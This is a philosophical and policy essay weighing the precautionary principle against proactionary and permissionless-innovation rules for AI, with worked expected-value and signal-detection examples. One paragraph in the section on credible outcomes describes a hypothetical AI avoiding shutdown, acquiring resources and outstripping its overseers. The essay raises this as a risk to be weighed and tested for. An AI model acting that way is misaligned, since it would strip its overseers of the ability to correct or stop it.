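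Supporters of precaution have replied in several ways. A 1999 account of the principle, summarised in the University of Copenhagen's *Precautionary principle*, also requires decision-makers to consider a range of alternatives, including doing nothing. This makes them consider more of the risks but does not tell them how to choose when every alternative has some. Other defenders say that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), answers that a government also acts when it issues a regulation, so it causes any harm the regulation does.

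According to Steel, a philosopher of science, critics argue that the weak version of the precautionary principle is trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that the strong version contradicts itself. He responds by letting the trigger and the remedy vary from case to case, subject to two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also count against it. Efficiency requires choosing the less costly of the precautions that meet the first requirement.

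Suppose someone supports a halt to AI development with the rule "if an activity might lead to catastrophe, ban it". A halt might also lead to catastrophe, because countries could go to war over enforcing it or a pandemic could kill millions whom better AI would have saved. The rule therefore bans the halt too, and the argument fails the consistency requirement. A supporter could switch to the rule "if there is scientific evidence that an activity could lead to catastrophe, replace it with something safer where feasible". The halt passes under this rule if there is such evidence about advanced AI and none about halting. But Steel's account also requires efficiency, so it would favour a gate over the halt if the gate could also be consistently recommended and cost less.

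This requirement seems to belong in any review of an AI proposal, but people can game it. Someone who knows the evidence can set the threshold so that the danger they fear just meets it and the dangers of their remedy fall just short. They should have to justify the threshold and accept the result when an opponent applies it to something else.

### Unspecified conditions and missing experiments

The philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002 that most versions of the precautionary principle share a structure: if an activity could cause a certain kind of harm, and the evidence linking the two reaches a certain level, then people should apply a certain remedy. Official texts tend to leave the harm, the level of evidence and the remedy unspecified, or to describe them with words such as "serious". Manson challenged supporters to produce a version with clearly defined terms.

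Steel replies that the blanks are meant to be adjustable, and that consistency and efficiency limit how people may fill them. This is reasonable for a principle that has to cover both pesticides and climate change, but a particular proposal still has to fill them in. A call to pause AI "because of serious risks" does not specify whether the harm is job losses or human extinction, what evidence would be enough to start the pause, or which models it would cover. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 article, questions whether precautionary practices can be ranked from weak to strong. A rule that requires little evidence and imposes a mild remedy is hard to compare with one that requires more evidence and imposes a ban.

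The bioethicists Søren Holm and John Harris fear that the precautionary principle would stifle discovery. They attacked it in *Nature* in 1999, using a definition that requires measures "that prevent the possibility of harm" (quoted in spiked's *Taking the debate to Europe*, 2004). They later gave the example of genetically modified plants. Uncertainty about these plants was greatest before anyone had produced one, when there were theoretical models of how they might do harm but no data to test the models. The principle would have forbidden the first experiment, so nobody would ever have found out whether the plants were dangerous.

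Their definition is stronger than the Rio Declaration, which doesn't require governments to remove every possibility of harm and allows them to consider cost. A milder rule would let researchers start in the laboratory, then move to small field trials and only then to farms, since mistakes do less damage in the early stages. Developers could similarly study a new AI model in a closed environment before releasing it. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, think AI systems in closed environments probably pose less severe risks.

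This answer depends on the first experiment being fairly safe. If even training a model could be too dangerous, as some supporters of an international halt fear, Holm and Harris's objection becomes somewhat stronger again. Those supporters need to explain how anyone would learn enough to end the halt, for example by studying existing models.

### Peterson's proof of incoherence

Sunstein argues that the principle conflicts with itself. The philosopher Martin Peterson tried to prove in 2006 that it conflicts with other principles of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the more powerful of his two theorems, in which "fatal" means any outcome bad enough to call for precaution. It has four premises:

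1. Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
2. Trade-offs: if a good outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for this.
3. Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people do not prefer the other.
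4. Order: people can rank all acts, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.

Peterson proved that these premises contradict one another. He found the last three reasonable, so he rejected precaution as a rule for choosing actions, though he allowed that it might still guide beliefs.

Suppose research programme A has a 1% chance of ending in disaster and a 50% chance of curing a major disease, while programme B has a 2% chance of disaster and a 90% chance of the cure. Under the precaution premise, A is the right choice if 2% is sufficiently more than 1%, however valuable the cure. Under the trade-off premise, by contrast, benefits can offset the chance of disaster.

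Boyer-Kassem makes three objections. First, the proof assumes that people can list every possible outcome, but some of the harms that precaution is meant to prevent came as surprises, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Second, anyone drawn to precaution thinks that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to offset, so they would reject the trade-off premise from the start. Third, the precaution premise compares acts only by their most likely route to disaster. Boyer-Kassem imagines engineers choosing how to repair a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose one method could kill the repair team in five ways, each with a 4% chance, and another could kill them in one way, with a 10% chance. Under the premise, the engineers would compare 4% with 10% and choose the first method, although its total risk is 20%.

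Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, repairs much of the proof. Stewart's version needs no complete ranking of acts and allows for values that people cannot compare. It also counts the total chance of a catastrophic outcome, so the nuclear plant example is no longer a counterexample. Only two premises remain, and they contradict each other. One is a form of precaution that rules out any act with a sufficiently higher chance of the same catastrophe, and the other is that at least one such act is acceptable. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, likewise finds it difficult to combine precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and more ordinary goods.

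The proof is now more general but less surprising. It shows that supporters of precaution must choose between an absolute rule and one that allows trade-offs, but it no longer exposes a hidden inconsistency in their position. We can therefore ask someone who wants to halt AI whether any benefit would justify a noticeably higher chance of catastrophe. If they say no, they must apply the same rule to other risky activities and to the halt itself. Otherwise, they need a way to weigh benefits against the added risk.

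Stewart proposes a two-step rule. The first step discards every option that isn't the best on any reasonable estimate of the probabilities. The second chooses, from the remaining options, the one with the highest expected value on its own least favourable estimate. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that building a model brings a benefit of 10 units or a harm of 200, and that reasonable estimates of the chance of harm run from 2% to 10%. The expected value of building then runs from a gain of 5.8 to a loss of 11. If a halt loses 6 units, building is better at 2% and halting is better at 10%, so both options survive the first step. The halt is chosen in the second because its loss of 6 is smaller than the loss of 11 from building. If the halt loses 12 units, it is never the best option, so the first step discards it. The rule is cautious, but supporters of a halt still have to estimate the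 loss from halting in order to apply it.

### Maximin and the cost in lives

Some supporters base precaution on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious, since it would rule out crossing the road to collect a fortune. John Rawls thought it made sense only under special conditions, and Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) builds on this idea. As Steel describes it, Gardiner's principle applies when people know nothing about the probabilities, every alternative to the precaution may end in catastrophe, and the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe and requires giving up very little.

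Restricting maximin in this way avoids Sunstein's contradiction, but Steel thinks it makes the principle trivial. Nearly any sensible rule recommends a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is certain to work. Most real disputes involve harder choices, and Gardiner's conditions give no guidance when a precaution requires more sacrifice or is less certain to work.

The conditions are still useful as a checklist. An immediate worldwide halt to AI development might come close to guaranteeing that nobody builds a catastrophically dangerous model, if every country obeyed it. But it would do considerable harm if more capable AI would have led to new medicines, because some patients would die waiting for them. A supporter may reply that human extinction would kill far more people. That is a serious argument, but it only works if extinction is likely enough to matter, so the supporter is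 no longer reasoning without probabilities. The European Union's AI Act includes a less drastic precaution, requiring ways to deactivate certain systems safely. These may cost little, but nobody can be sure that they would work on a system more intelligent than its operators.

People who publish estimates of AI risk also weaken the case for maximin, unless they consider those estimates worthless. But precaution may not depend on ignorance of the probabilities. Lara Buchak argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that precaution is better founded on risk avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are known. On this view, someone could accept a 5% estimate of catastrophe and still favour more caution than maximising the average outcome would require.

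Sunstein later defended a narrow precautionary principle for catastrophes in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Where a risk is catastrophic and regulators cannot reliably estimate its probability, he accepts special measures against the worst case, as long as regulators also consider what the measures cost and which new risks they create. Sunstein therefore can't be cited as an opponent of all precaution against extreme AI risks. He objects to considering the risks on only one side of a decision.

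### Ruin

Nassim Taleb and his co-authors gave a different reason for strictness in 2014. They distinguish local harm from ruin, which spreads through a whole system and allows no recovery. For risks of global ruin, they would require an activity's proponents to show with near-certainty that it is safe. This resembles the prohibition version but applies only to a small set of activities.

The argument is that a risk that looks acceptable once may be unacceptable when taken repeatedly. If an activity carries a probability *p* of ruin each time, the chance of surviving *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows. With a 1% risk per round, the chance of survival falls to about half after 69 rounds. The benefits of earlier rounds don't compensate for ruin, because nobody is left to enjoy them.

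But the formula assumes the risk stays the same in every round. If the risk starts at 1% and people learn enough from each round to halve it, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 98%. For AI, the argument is strongest if each new generation of models is at least as dangerous as the one before, and weaker if safety research keeps up. The argument also applies to a long halt, which means many rounds of exposure if a world without advanced AI runs a yearly risk of ruin from engineered pandemics or nuclear war that AI would reduce.

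Whether an AI failure would stay local is partly an empirical question. Kolt and colleagues note that many products rely on the same underlying model, so a small defect in that model can appear in all of them at once. They compare this with power cuts that bring down internet connections, which then cause further power cuts. The risk grows as people connect AI to more of their infrastructure. This supports stricter rules for AI that controls water or electricity than for AI in an isolated laboratory. However, humanity might still recover from a failure that spreads widely.

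### Credible and merely conceivable outcomes

A principle that required precautions against every imaginable catastrophe would again rule out those same precautions, because, as Manson pointed out, any precaution could conceivably lead to catastrophe too. For example, it is conceivable that God severely punishes people who form their beliefs in order to avoid future harm. Many supporters therefore require the feared outcome to have some minimum plausibility. The philosopher Hopster lists their names for this threshold, including Gardiner's "realistic outcomes" and Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". Steel agrees that such thresholds exclude fanciful cases but says they don't prevent contradictions, because the dangers of the precaution may also be plausible.

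One way to apply the threshold is to ask for a mechanism that scientists find plausible. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes one for AI, drawing on Bostrom. A system with almost any goal would have reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both would help it reach that goal. If it also became more capable than the people overseeing it, they might be unable to stop it. Researchers can test parts of this account, for example by checking whether models interfere with attempts to shut them down. That makes the outcome more than conceivable, though it doesn't show how likely the whole sequence is.

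Requiring a known mechanism can rule out precautions against real dangers, because some harms have happened that nobody had described in advance. The AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and Kolt and colleagues object that this largely ignores unpredictable failures that spread between systems. Matching the remedy to the evidence may be a sensible compromise. The general possibility of surprises is a good reason to monitor AI systems and prepare for emergencies, since both help against many dangers. A halt is a much greater sacrifice, so its supporters should be able to say what they expect to go wrong.

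### Precaution in recent arguments about AI

AEI doubts that precautionary regulation suits generative AI. It prefers rules for specific uses, arguing that the European approach, which sorts applications by expected risk and requires testing of the riskiest, was designed for an older kind of AI. This is mainly an objection to one remedy. Rules for specific uses may work well for medical advice or hiring, but they do little about a danger that arises while a company is still developing a general-purpose model.

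Kolt and colleagues recommend acting early, even on limited information. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which border closures work best before the disease has spread and may be useless by the time officials fully understand it. This comparison shows why waiting for evidence can be a mistake, but it doesn't show that any given restriction is worthwhile, since closing borders early is wasteful if the disease turns out to be mild.

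Druzin and colleagues make the most ambitious recent use of the precautionary principle, arguing that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They treat it as a general principle of international law, so a lack of scientific certainty cannot excuse inaction. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which they read as requiring states to protect people against grave but uncertain threats.

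The legal premise is open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Sunstein quotes a 1997 article reporting divided opinion on whether it had become binding custom, and an American official who in 2002 called a universal precautionary principle mythical. Druzin and colleagues also vary their wording. In one place they say the principle forbids postponing preventive measures, much as the Rio Declaration does, and in another they say it demands "extreme caution" whenever the probability of serious harm is unclear. The first wording is easier to defend as existing law, but it supports a less demanding duty.

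The right to life, applied evenly, also protects people whom AI might save. Druzin and colleagues answer that the benefits of AI do not justify delaying regulation of its existential risk. This is a good reply to someone who opposes all regulation, but it does not establish how strict the rules should be. They also describe companies and countries as trapped in a race that none can safely leave on its own, so a halt by one state could not guarantee safety. A state might fulfil the duty they propose by requiring safety tests and negotiating with other states, so anyone who cites that duty to support a pause still has to show why such measures would not be enough.

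## Examining the case for going ahead

Opponents of precaution have proposed rules that let people try an uncertain new technology unless somebody gives a good reason to stop them. Supporters of such rules often attribute precaution to status quo bias, but they may themselves have a pro-innovation bias, which is an unwarranted preference for going ahead with a technology because it is new or promises progress.

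### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher who chaired the Extropy Institute, developed the proactionary principle after a summit the institute held in 2004. Under the principle, people are free to experiment by default, and anyone who wants a restriction must justify it and account for the benefits that would be lost. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) argues that supporters of precaution imagine the worst about a technology but never about doing without it. It recommends relying instead on the common law, which makes people liable for the injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was.

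The text announces nine component rules and then lists ten. In the order in which a decision-maker might use them, they come to roughly this:

1. List the reasonable options, including doing nothing, and hear from everyone affected.
2. Forecast the effects of each option by explicit, published methods, with disinterested experts and someone to argue the opposite case. Count lost opportunities, and treat natural and technological risks alike.
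3. Consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable. If the technology also has benefits, discount the harm according to how well people could adapt to it.
4. Keep any restriction in proportion to the harm, and prefer measures with the highest payoff for their cost.
5. Set a trigger for revisiting the decision once conditions may have changed.

The November 2005 draft of *The Proactionary Principle* (More, 2005) includes a further rule that decision-makers should respect people's different values and let them make their own trade-offs where feasible.

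A careful supporter of precaution could accept most of this. It favours going ahead mainly because of the burden of proof and the discount for adaptation, and the discount can decide the result by itself. The model in the earlier example loses 11 units on average because it has a 10% chance of causing 200 units of harm. If people expect to adapt to three quarters of that harm, it counts as only 50 units, and the model gains 4 units on average. The discount is sensible where people can adapt, but whoever applies it should have to explain how they would do so.

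The rules also conflict when a harm is irreversible but unproven. More gives irreversible effects priority over temporary ones, but he also puts immediate threats before distant ones and known threats before hypothetical ones. Human extinction caused by AI would be irreversible, but it is hypothetical and, on many forecasts, distant. The requirement of significant probability could exclude it. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 units is an expected loss of 100, five times that of the harm in the example above, but a decision-maker who considers 1% insignificant would never weigh it.

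### Risk-taking as a duty

Steve Fuller, a philosopher and sociologist, and Veronika Lipińska went further in their book *The Proactionary Imperative*. According to a review by David and Meredith, they claim that precaution holds back human potential by putting protection from harm above the possible benefits of risky experiments. In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, Fuller (2014) argues that people today are in debt to ancestors whose experiments were risky and often violent. He says people today should honour that debt by taking comparable risks, while monitoring the results better, publishing them and compensating anyone who is harmed.

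This makes risk-taking close to a duty, though Fuller softens it for ordinary citizens. In an essay for the Lifeboat Foundation, he suggests that people may need a right rather than a duty to take part in science, so that they can organise and press researchers to study the public's concerns.

In *A Response to Michael Crow*, Fuller (2015) likens his position to Donald Campbell's "experimenting society", where people make their mistakes in public so that everyone can learn from them, and names the philosopher Karl Popper's "open society" as his template. He accepts that some experiments will do harm, which is more candid than promising that innovation will be safe. A developer who expects to pay for harm also has a reason to prevent it. But while compensation works for a failed medical trial, it can't work for extinction, because it requires a victim someone can identify, a payer with enough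 money and a court or government still able to enforce the payment. Fuller also concedes, in Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, that the hopeful psychology behind his principle also lay behind the global financial crisis, though he thinks a version of it has done better over longer periods.

### Permissionless innovation and the innovation principle

Thierer (2016) argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, innovators should not need officials' approval in advance and society can deal with problems later. His main argument is that people learn by trial and error, so a government that prevents every possible mistake also prevents that learning. He expects education, social norms and the courts to handle most problems better than advance regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites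 him to support a similar complaint, that the instinct to legislate is usually stronger than the justification for it.

Thierer accepts some precaution, such as controls on uranium and bazookas, and says it might make sense when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. But he says officials should carry out a rigorous benefit-cost analysis before regulating. He doesn't ask innovators for a similar one before they launch a product, so when nobody can do the analysis, the product goes ahead.

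The innovation principle began as a lobbying proposal. Kaivanto recounts that since 2013 a group of European industrial companies has asked EU institutions to ensure that the effect of any proposed rule on innovation is "fully assessed and addressed". This could mean only that officials have to count the benefits a regulation would prevent, but "addressed" could also require them to remove every negative effect on innovation. The European Commission adopted a version of the principle and applied it to AI, but the EU has no agreed definition of it.

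In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, claims that the overwhelming majority of innovations benefit society and pose "modest and not irreversible risks". It concludes that governments should encourage AI and fix specific problems if they occur. In its view, they should regulate only where the potential harm is more than minor and markets, courts and existing laws are unlikely to prevent it.

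| Position | Default | Burden of proof | Costs to count | When the risk is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak precaution (Rio) | Not stated | Not stated | Serious or irreversible damage, and the cost of preventing it | Don't use uncertainty to delay cost-effective protection |
| Prohibition version of precaution | Stop | On the developer | Damage from the technology | Stop until evidence rules out the damage |
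| European industry's innovation principle | Not stated | Not stated | Effects of regulation on innovation | Not stated |
| More | Go ahead | On whoever wants a restriction | Direct effects and lost opportunities | Deal with known threats first |
| Thierer | Go ahead | On whoever wants a restriction | Benefits and costs of the restriction | Keep experimenting and adapt |
| ITIF | Go ahead | On whoever wants a restriction | Lost innovation, and harms that are more than minor | Wait, then fix problems that occur |

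Kaivanto argues that weak precaution and a weak innovation principle are compatible. Both allow a government to act before scientists are certain, and together they require it to weigh the harm from a mistaken stop as well as from a mistaken approval. The strong forms each treat a different one of these mistakes as too bad to trade against the other, so when nobody knows the risk, the choice of default determines the decision.

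Kaivanto calls ITIF's version the mirror image of the prohibition version. That is a little harsh, since ITIF accepts some regulation and concedes that precaution makes sense for nuclear power. The description better fits ITIF's slogan that "speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits". Every harm is speculative before it happens, so anyone who applied the slogan strictly could never prevent a harm from happening the first time.

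A regulatory sandbox puts the weak forms into practice. It lets a company test a product under supervision, for a limited time and on a limited scale, while the regulator learns what could go wrong. But Kaivanto doubts that sandboxes can handle general-purpose AI models, because these models have so many possible uses that nobody could list the downsides of allowing or stopping them.

### Testing for bias towards going ahead

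Supporters of these rules often argue from history. *The Proactionary Principle* claims that precaution would have prevented electricity, X-rays and chlorinated water, and ITIF recalls a New Jersey town that in 1982 banned pedestrians from wearing a Walkman while crossing the street. These examples are fair warnings about excessive caution, but they are selective and leave out harmful technologies such as asbestos. Thierer adds that people have proved remarkably resilient to change. They have, but we can study this record only because humanity survived all its earlier inventions, so it is limited evidence that we will survive new ones.

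Even if nearly all innovations are harmless, a particular one may not be. ITIF makes an exception for nuclear power, so its disagreement with people who fear AI is largely about whether AI is more like a nuclear reactor or a Walkman. In 2019 ITIF answered by quoting the head of a robotics company, who compared the chance of building Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, to the chance of accidentally building the space station from Lego. This falls far short of the explicit forecasts by disinterested experts that More demands.

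More's rule that natural and technological risks should be treated alike can be used to test for pro-innovation bias. Suppose astronomers announced a 5% chance that an asteroid would destroy humanity within ten years. Most people would want to pay for a defence straight away. Someone who would act on that estimate but ignore an equal one for AI needs to explain the difference. They might say that AI also brings benefits, or that the estimate for AI is much less reliable. Without such a reason, they may be judging AI more leniently because it is an innovation.

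Thierer includes irreversible harm among his grounds for precaution, and More ranks it above temporary harm. But Thierer also looks for harm that is immediate and highly probable, and by the time a harm meets those conditions, it may be too late to prevent. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall the copies if somebody later finds a dangerous use for them.

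Fixing problems afterwards has worked where harm was visible and the company still controlled its product. When people complained that Google Street View invaded their privacy, Google blurred number plates and lowered its cameras. This approach works less well when the harm falls on outsiders. Holbrook and Briggle describe companies experimenting with drilling techniques to make wells more productive. The companies had promising earlier results and could judge the risk to their profits, but they did not account for what the chemicals might do to groundwater. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. Any repair that requires removing AI from a power grid that has come to depend on it will be slow and expensive.

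Financial interest is the easiest charge to make. *AI Risks* (2023) warns lawmakers that potential business revenue motivates some participants in the AI debate, and Kaivanto reports that critics see the European innovation principle as a way for corporate lobbyists to neutralise precaution. Thierer replies that he is defending the general freedom to experiment, not corporate profits, and that established companies also exploit fear of new technology. ITIF gives the example of a taxi industry group that urged New York in 2017 to ban self-driving cars for 50 years. A financial interest on either side is a reason to check an argument against independent evidence, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

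People with no money at stake can also be biased. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults and found that concern about AI was associated with whether people generally favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation. A general view of technology is a reasonable starting point, but someone whose view of AI never changes, whatever researchers discover, is probably not responding to evidence about AI.

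### Comparing real technology with ideal regulation

Supporters of going ahead can reply that their critics use an unfair standard. In 1969, the economist Harold Demsetz criticized people who compare a real market with an ideal one and conclude that the market has failed. *Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) applies his argument to AI policy and finds three versions of the same mistake.

In the "grass is always greener" fallacy, critics point out the faults of AI or its developers and assume that human decision-makers or governments would do better. But an algorithm's mistakes do not show that a person would make fewer. In the "free lunch" fallacy, critics ignore the remedy's downsides. Zhang's example is a Chinese rule on generative AI so strict that companies make their chatbots refuse to answer. In the "people could be different" fallacy, critics compare AI with a world without risk or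 human weakness, for instance by requiring AI to explain its decisions more fully than people can explain theirs.

This is a useful check on any proposed restriction, though Zhang says it refutes no particular proposal. It applies equally to proposals to leave AI alone. Zhang writes that companies under "sufficient market forces" will make their systems safer automatically and continuously, which sounds like an ideal market. He admits that self-regulation works best when users can see the improvement. Customers can see whether a chatbot answers well, but not whether it would help somebody make a weapon. Zhang also asks regulators to show how AI magnifies existing risks, which helps little with unprecedented dangers.

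### Resilience and preparation

Some writers reject the choice between precaution and going ahead. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) classify positions by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. They think many AI executives ignore the obstacles, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI's capabilities. Other people treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and insist that AI fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. One of their examples is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

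Their alternative is to reform institutions and make society more resilient, or better able to withstand harm and recover from it. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They would look for ways to speed up testing rather than ignore the delay or treat it as permanent. They regard resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made it their main approach to catastrophic risk in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued there that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary, controllable technology.

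Resilience helps against many dangers, including ones nobody has predicted. Whether it is enough depends on how much time society has and whether it could recover. Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to change slowly, which delays both the effects of AI and the defences. They report that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, since expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. If that changes soon, capabilities could advance faster than the reforms. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the earlier essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may explain its readership but is not evidence against its forecasts.

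The resilience position also attracts money. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". AI developers may find resilience more convenient than limits on their models, because much of the work falls to others. They should face the same scrutiny as the European industrial companies.

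In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend that governments prepare to regulate AI without deciding now whether to do so. They argue that markets handle risks to national security and democracy badly, while strict precaution could drive development to countries with less oversight. They say governments should require developers to report on their models, protect whistleblowers, learn to test models before release, and write legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Building this capacity takes years, so a government that waits for certainty may start too late.

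Winter and Bullock say their measures would burden companies only negligibly, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost. That is plausible for whistleblower protection but less so for mandatory testing, which they also want governments to be able to carry out. They also assume that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. Someone who doubts this has less reason to let development continue during the preparations. Their plan keeps a government's choices open only if AI developers do nothing irreversible in the meantime, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights.

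## Weighing a mistaken stop against a mistaken approval

People who favour precaution mostly fear a mistaken approval, while those who favour going ahead mostly fear a mistaken stop. Anyone who can roughly estimate how bad each mistake would be can calculate how likely harm must be for stopping to be the better choice. They can also run the calculation in reverse to find how heavily a person weighs losses.

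### The stopping threshold

Let *B* be the benefit of a technology if it is safe, *L* the loss if it is unsafe, and *p* the probability that it is unsafe. Stopping the technology brings neither the benefit nor the loss, so it counts as zero. The expected value of going ahead is

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

Stopping is right when this is negative, which happens when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *L*). If *B* is 100 and *L* is 1,000, the threshold is 100/1,100, or 9.1%.

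Loss aversion lowers the threshold. Someone who counts losses double, which is about the average in experiments, treats *L* as 2,000 and stops at any risk above 100/2,100, or 4.8%. At a risk of 5% they would stop, even though going ahead gains 45 units on average by their own figures. Loss aversion is their only reason to stop unless they can give another, such as the risk avoidance that Buchak defends. A stop at 15% doesn't need the extra weight, because going ahead loses 65 units on average even when losses count once.

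| Chance that the technology is unsafe | Average result of going ahead | Average result with losses doubled | Weight on losses at which stopping breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +89 | +79 | 9.9 |
| 5% | +45 | −5 | 1.9 |
| 15% | −65 | −215 | 0.57 |

Someone who already counts on the benefit, by contrast, sees a stop as a loss of 100 and a failure as a loss of 1,100. Doubling both figures leaves this person's threshold at 9.1%. But if they double only the forgone benefit, they won't stop until the risk passes 200/1,200, or 16.7%, so they would go ahead at 15%, which is the opposite mistake.

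A stop can also do harm of its own. Kaivanto gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons, which countries phased out to protect the ozone layer. Some replacements turned out to be toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. If a stop does 20 units of harm whatever happens, the threshold rises to 120/1,100, or 10.9%.

Kaivanto therefore wants regulators to choose a specific measure before they estimate the losses, since each measure has its own threshold. Suppose a testing requirement would forfeit 10 units of benefit if the technology is safe and prevent 300 units of harm if it is unsafe. The requirement is worth imposing if the probability that the technology is unsafe exceeds 10/310, or 3.2%. Supporting it at a probability of 5% is not evidence of loss aversion, even though a complete stop at that probability would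 be hard to justify without loss aversion.

### Working backwards from a verdict

The last column of the table gives the weight on losses, (1 − *p*)*B*/(*pL*), at which a person would be indifferent between stopping and going ahead. Someone who accepts the figures and wants a stop at 5% must weight losses at least 1.9 times as heavily as equal gains. Wanting a stop at 1% would require a weight of almost ten, about five times the average in experiments. Ordinary loss aversion is unlikely to explain that, so a person who wants a stop at 1% probably believes the loss would be much greater than 1,000. Someone who would go ahead at 15% is counting losses at no more than 57% of their stated size.

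This only works if people state their figures before they give their verdict. Someone who calls for a stop at 5% might think the loss is 1,000 and double it, or might think it is 2,000 and not double it. People can also adjust their estimates afterwards to fit the verdict they prefer.

They can also ask at what probability of the loss they would change their mind. Someone who would switch at 2% treats the loss as 49 times the benefit, and someone who would switch at 20% treats it as four times the benefit. They can then compare that ratio with what they believe about the two outcomes. Some people will answer that no probability is low enough, and the calculation can't help them because they put no finite size on the loss. Kaivanto calls such commitments protected values, and gives the example of a person who thinks no economic gain could justify the extinction of a single species.

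### How much the evidence can change the decision

The basic rule treats *p* as known, but in practice regulators start with a rough estimate and then look at test results, which can be misleading. Kaivanto models this with signal detection theory, a statistical method for deciding from noisy evidence whether something is present.

In a hypothetical case, researchers give every technology a danger score. Unsafe technologies score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of safe ones. d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of scores within each group. When d′ is 2, a randomly chosen unsafe technology outscores a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time. When d′ is 0.2, it does so 56% of the time, and when d′ is zero, the score is no better than a coin toss.

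The regulator picks a cutoff and intervenes when a score is above it. A low cutoff leads to more mistaken stops and a high one to more mistaken approvals. To find the best cutoff, the regulator asks how many times more likely a given score is if the technology is unsafe than if it is safe. Intervening is right when the answer is greater than

(1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a mistaken stop)/(cost of a mistaken approval)

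where *p* is the estimate before testing. With a prior risk of 5% and costs of 100 and 1,000, this comes to 1.9, the same figure as in the table above. If a test result is only 1.5 times as likely for an unsafe technology, the regulator should let the technology go ahead.

The next table applies the rule to the same costs. The last two columns give the share of technologies that a regulator using the best cutoff would stop.

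| Risk before testing | d′ | Unsafe technologies stopped | Safe technologies stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 75% | 9% |
| 5% | 0.2 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 15% | 2 | 90% | 24% |
| 15% | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.7% |

When the evidence is good, the decision depends on the test result, but when it is poor, the best cutoff is so extreme that hardly any result would change the decision. Kaivanto therefore concludes that the regulator should stop the technology now if almost every possible result would lead to a stop, and let it go ahead now if almost none would. In between, the results matter, so the regulator should wait and monitor. The regulator also has to define "almost" by deciding how small a chance of a surprising result to ignore. Kaivanto can add the value of waiting for better research to the loss from a mistaken approval, but the model works without it.

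"Wait and monitor" is too vague to act on because it leaves open what happens to the technology in the meantime. Monitoring amounts to a provisional approval if millions of people already use the AI model, and to a provisional stop if the developer must wait for the results before releasing it.

When d′ is zero, the middle answer disappears, and the decision depends only on the prior risk and how bad each mistake would be. Small differences of opinion can then lead to opposite verdicts. At a risk of 9%, going ahead gains 1 unit on average, and at 10% it loses 10. Kaivanto uses this to explain polarisation over AI. People who don't trust risk research treat d′ as zero, so one group demands a ban and another wants no restrictions, although their estimates may not be far apart. Lack of evidence therefore makes the decision depend more heavily on how bad each mistake would be, and each side has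 to defend its view of that. It doesn't by itself justify caution or boldness.

### Where supervised trials fit

A regulatory sandbox, the limited, supervised trial described earlier, is one way to make the middle answer workable. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau started a forerunner in 2012, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority popularized the term in 2016. Kaivanto cites a database that listed 142 active sandboxes worldwide, most of them not limited to AI. Sandboxes usually run for about six months.

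In the model, the limits on size and time prevent large losses from either mistake during the trial, and the results raise d′ before the regulator makes the larger decision. In 2024, Britain's medicines regulator opened AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices intended for the National Health Service. A hospital can compare such a device's diagnoses with those of doctors and stop using it if it does worse.

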